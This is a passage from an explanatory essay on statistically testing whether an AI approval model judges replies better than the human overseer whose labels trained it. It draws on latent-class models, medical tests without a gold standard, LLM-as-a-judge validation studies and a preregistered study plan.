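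Shared errors also change how the developer should treat a contested case. When the panel sides with the overseer against the model, the model is right 28 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. With the shared errors, it is right 58 per cent of the time, because the overseer and the panel are often wrong together.

The three agreements alone wouldn't reveal the problem, since three accuracies can fit them exactly. A fourth judge provides a check. If all the errors are independent, then

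$$(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{34}-1)=(2A_{13}-1)(2A_{24}-1)$$

and a clear violation means that some judges share errors. But suppose all four follow the same mistaken rule, such as "reject anything blunt", and differ only through independent slips. The check will pass, and the formula will measure how closely each judge follows the rule.

### When the model learns from the overseer

An approval model trained on the overseer's labels violates the independence assumption because it learns her systematic errors along with her values. Suppose the model misjudges 10 in every 100 replies, the overseer also misjudges 8 of those 10, and the panel's errors are independent of both. The model and the overseer then agree on 86 per cent of replies, instead of the 74 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The formula estimates the model's accuracy at 99 per cent, when it is actually 90, and gives 87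 per cent for the overseer and 79 for the panel.

These accuracies are wrong, but the model still ranks above the overseer. Dividing one equation by another shows why:

$$\frac{2a_{\text{model}}-1}{2a_{\text{overseer}}-1}=\frac{2A_{\text{model, panel}}-1}{2A_{\text{overseer, panel}}-1}$$

The formula ranks the model and the overseer only by how often each agrees with the panel. Errors that the model copies from the overseer can't reverse this ranking unless the panel makes them too. The developer should therefore worry most about errors that the panel shares with the model or the overseer.

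He could reduce the copying by training a model on other people's labels. But that model predicts what those people approve of, so it may miss what is distinctive about the overseer's values. People from the same culture or profession may also share her errors, and then the model would learn them anyway.

He could instead add the shared errors to the equations as a fourth unknown. With only three agreements, the equations then no longer have a single solution. The table shows four solutions that fit agreements of .74, .78 and .89 exactly, assuming the model's errors are independent of the other two judges' errors.

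| Overseer and panel wrong together | Model's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of replies (independent errors) | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| 7% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| 12% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 18.5% | 100% | 74% | 78% |

The developer can report this range instead of a single estimate. Unless the panel and the overseer tend to avoid each other's errors, the model's accuracy is between 79 and 100 per cent, and the model is more accurate than the overseer if she and the panel are both wrong on more than 7 per cent of replies. Readers can debate whether that much shared error is plausible.

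### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test when no existing test is perfect. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* explains that they usually compare the new test with a "gold standard" that they assume is always right. Sensitivity is the share of infected people a test detects, and specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears.

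*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* describes a study in which patients in Thailand each had five tests for a bacterial infection: a culture, in which a lab tries to grow the bacterium from a sample, and four blood tests. The researchers first treated the culture as the gold standard. They then fitted a latent-class model in which every test, including the culture, could be wrong.

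Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are infected, and the culture detects 300 of them with no false positives. A blood test is positive for 95 per cent of infected people and negative for 95 per cent of the others. Of the 700 patients with a negative culture, 575 also have a negative blood test, so the blood test's specificity appears to be only 82 per cent. Most of its apparent false positives are infections that the culture missed.

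The assumption that errors are independent often fails in medicine too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons. Different tests may measure the same substance, or every test may work better when the disease is severe. Similarly, some value judgments are harder for everyone. Suppose three judges who have never met are always right on the easy half of the replies and right on 60 per cent of the hard half. Each is right on 80 per cent overall. Any two of them agree on 76 per cent, compared with 68 per cent if their errors were independent, so the formula overestimates each judge's accuracy at 86 per cent.

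Ideally, the analyst would use knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones share errors. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, added a term for the dependence between tests and found that the data were no longer enough to give a unique estimate. They developed an algorithm that limits the number of these terms. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, studied simulated tests with various kinds of dependence. They evaluated a method that pulls the dependence terms towards zero, for analysts who don't know which tests share errors.

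Outside evidence can also supply information missing from the data. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* used existing evidence about a standard test's accuracy to estimate how much a new test adds. In its simulations, ignoring shared errors made the new test look more useful than it was.

A developer can get some outside evidence by counting how often the overseer and the panel are both wrong on replies where a document settles the verdict. If they are both wrong on 1 per cent of these replies, a figure of 7 per cent for all replies needs explaining. Possibly they share values, which would lead to shared mistakes only where no document can settle the verdict. A patient either has an infection or does not, whichever tests doctors use, but with value judgments the class that the method infers may be only a taste that the judges share.

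### The alternative annotator test

AI researchers have a similar problem when they use language models to replace human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, check whether the language model or the omitted annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. Ties count for both.
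3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the omitted annotator, after subtracting a margin $\varepsilon$ from the annotator's score because people cost more.
4. Repeat the comparison for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of .2 for experts, .15 for trained workers and .1 for online crowd workers. They applied the test to six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. The models date from 2024, so the pass rates are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. No model passed on the dataset of judgments about which of two chatbot conversations was better, which is probably the closest of the ten to an overseer's approval. On another dataset, experts assessed emotional support for queer teenagers. Every model passed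 for sensitivity but failed on four of the ten questions. The models tended to do poorly on tasks that needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

To apply the test to an approval model, a developer could treat the overseer as the annotator who is left out. Suppose the model is closer to the other annotators on 15 of 100 replies, the overseer is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. With a margin of .2, the model passes this comparison although it did slightly worse. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, a language model that was exactly as accurate as the people passed at a margin of .2 with fewer than 50 items, but failed at margins below .1. At margins below .05, no model passed on more than one of the ten real datasets. Passing with a positive margin therefore shows that a model is an acceptable replacement, but not that it is better than the person it replaces.

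To support a claim that a model is better than the overseer, Calderon and colleagues recommend setting the margin to zero and comparing both with known right answers. Without such answers, a developer can still set the margin to zero, but would learn only whether the model or the overseer is closer to the other annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a model that always gives the majority's verdict gets a perfect score on their measure, so it scores higher than an overseer who is right when the majority is wrong.

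Results can also mislead when most items have the same label. In one dataset, experts rated news summaries for consistency from 1 to 5 and gave 89 per cent of them a 5. The only model that passed on consistency also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass too, and suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined 21 language models used as judges and criticised the common practice of reporting the percentage of exact matches. This figure makes no allowance for chance and so overstates how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

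The original test requires the same people to label every item, but *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item and replaces one with the language model's label. The model passes if the mixed labels agree with one another about as well as the all-human labels do. A model could therefore fail because it lacks a prejudice that the human labelers share.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

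These methods treat each person's verdict as an attempt at one right answer. But someone may think that approving and rejecting a reply are both reasonable, and a form that allows only one answer doesn't record this. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how such forms affect which language model is chosen as a judge. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, the usual methods selected judges that performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected by the researchers' own method.

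Suppose 100 people consider the blunt reply. Forty think only approval is reasonable, 20 think only rejection is, and 40 accept either. If the last 40 pick at random, about 60 people approve. If they all reject, only 40 approve, so the majority changes even though nobody's view has. An approval model could match the group on which answers are reasonable and still appear to disagree with it, because it resolves doubtful cases the other way.

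An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that when people can pick only one verdict, their answers don't reveal how many would have accepted both, even if nobody makes a mistake. The form has to offer an option for each possible view, such as "either verdict is reasonable". In simulations, judges picked using one rating per item with such an option were as good as those picked using three ratings per item without it. How people resolved doubtful cases often affected the choice of judge more than their random errors did.

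The earlier version also tested five language models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The ratings combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to guess what share of the people in that group would also have accepted "toxic". The results depended on this guess, even though the ratings stayed the same. If the share was zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with people about whether to allow a comment in 61 per cent of cases, and Mistral Small did so in 6 per cent. If the share was 40 per cent, Sonnet agreed with people in 42 per cent of cases and Mistral in 100 per cent.

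### Separating bias from doubt

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds on Dawid and Skene's approach for comparisons between two replies, A and B. For each pair, it estimates the probabilities that A is better, that B is better and that they tie. It also estimates how often each person makes each kind of error, and how strongly each language model favours the reply that comes first.

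To measure that last bias, the researchers show the language model every pair in both orders, because a single order can't separate the bias from the model's preference. Suppose the model prefers A 80 per cent of the time when A comes first and 40 per cent of the time when A comes second. The odds for A are 4 to 1 in the first order and 2 to 3 in the second. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root cancels the advantage of coming first and leaves odds of about 1.63 to 1, or a 62 per cent preference for A.

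Zhang and colleagues planted known errors in 1,000 artificial comparisons. BayesJudge closely estimated the people's error rates and distinguished a language model with a position bias from one without. When the researchers forced the artificial judges to choose a winner in every tie, BayesJudge could no longer estimate how often the replies were equally good.

They then used real ratings of news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers, plus verdicts from the language model GPT-4o-mini. For each person, they hid that person's ratings on some pairs and predicted them from everyone else's.

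| Evidence used | Experts' verdicts predicted | Crowd workers' verdicts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Language model only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the language model made the estimates much better at predicting experts and much worse at predicting crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues explain that crowd workers dominate the consensus when only people's ratings are used, and that the language model moves it towards the experts. No method in their comparison was best for both groups, so the estimated right answer depended on whose judgments went into it. For summaries, a developer has some reason to prefer the experts, but for the blunt reply he would again have to choose between counsellors and editors.

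BayesJudge also assumes that people are more likely to report the right verdict than any particular wrong one, and that their errors are independent given the quality of the two replies. It cannot detect a prejudice that everyone shares.

### A study plan

No statistical method removes the need to choose standards carefully, so the developer should make his main choices before he sees any results. He can preregister the study by publishing its plan in advance. The plan for the overseer and her approval model might be as follows.

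The model is "better" if it comes closer to the overseer's informed judgment, whether or not her values are right.

The first standard is a blind panel that looks up the facts and applies the overseer's written principles. The second is the overseer's own fresh verdict some months later, after she has read the same facts but no arguments from the model. The two are likely to err in different ways, since the panel may read its own values into her principles and she may repeat her earlier mistakes. Because repeated mistakes would make her look more accurate than she is, a win for the model on the second standard would be especially convincing.

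The developer draws contested cases at random from replies he did not use in training. He mixes in some uncontested cases and weights the two groups by how common each is among all replies, so that he can estimate how often the panel agrees with each side overall.

**Number of cases.** If the model is right on 60 per cent of contested cases, he would need about 260 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of a clear result with a perfect standard. If the panel is wrong on a fifth of the cases, and its errors favour neither side, it will agree with the model on only 56 per cent, and he will need about 700. At one hour per judgment, a panel of five would take 3,500 hours in total to judge them, so he may only be able to test for a larger difference.

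**Decision rule.** With 700 contested cases, a standard favours the model if it agrees with the model on at least 376, and favours the overseer if it agrees with the model on at most 324. If the number is from 325 to 375, the result is undecided.

| Panel favours | Later verdicts favour | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | The model is better |
| Overseer | Overseer | The overseer is better |
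| Model | Overseer | No winner. Check whether the panel applied values she rejects |
| Overseer | Model | No winner. Check whether the panel shares mistakes she has since corrected |
| Either is undecided | | No winner |

The plan should also commit the developer to keeping the overseer's verdicts if there is no winner, since the model is the proposed replacement.

If both standards favour the same side, the developer calculates how much shared error would reverse the result, as in the table of possible accuracies. He publishes that figure with the result, along with how often the panel and the overseer were both wrong about a reply when a document could settle the matter.

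Suppose the panel backs the model on 391 of the 700 cases, and the overseer, in her later verdicts, backs it on 340. The panel favours the model, but the overseer's later verdicts don't clearly favour either side, so there is no winner under the registered rule. A developer who chose his standard afterwards could have reported only the panel's verdicts and announced that the model was better.
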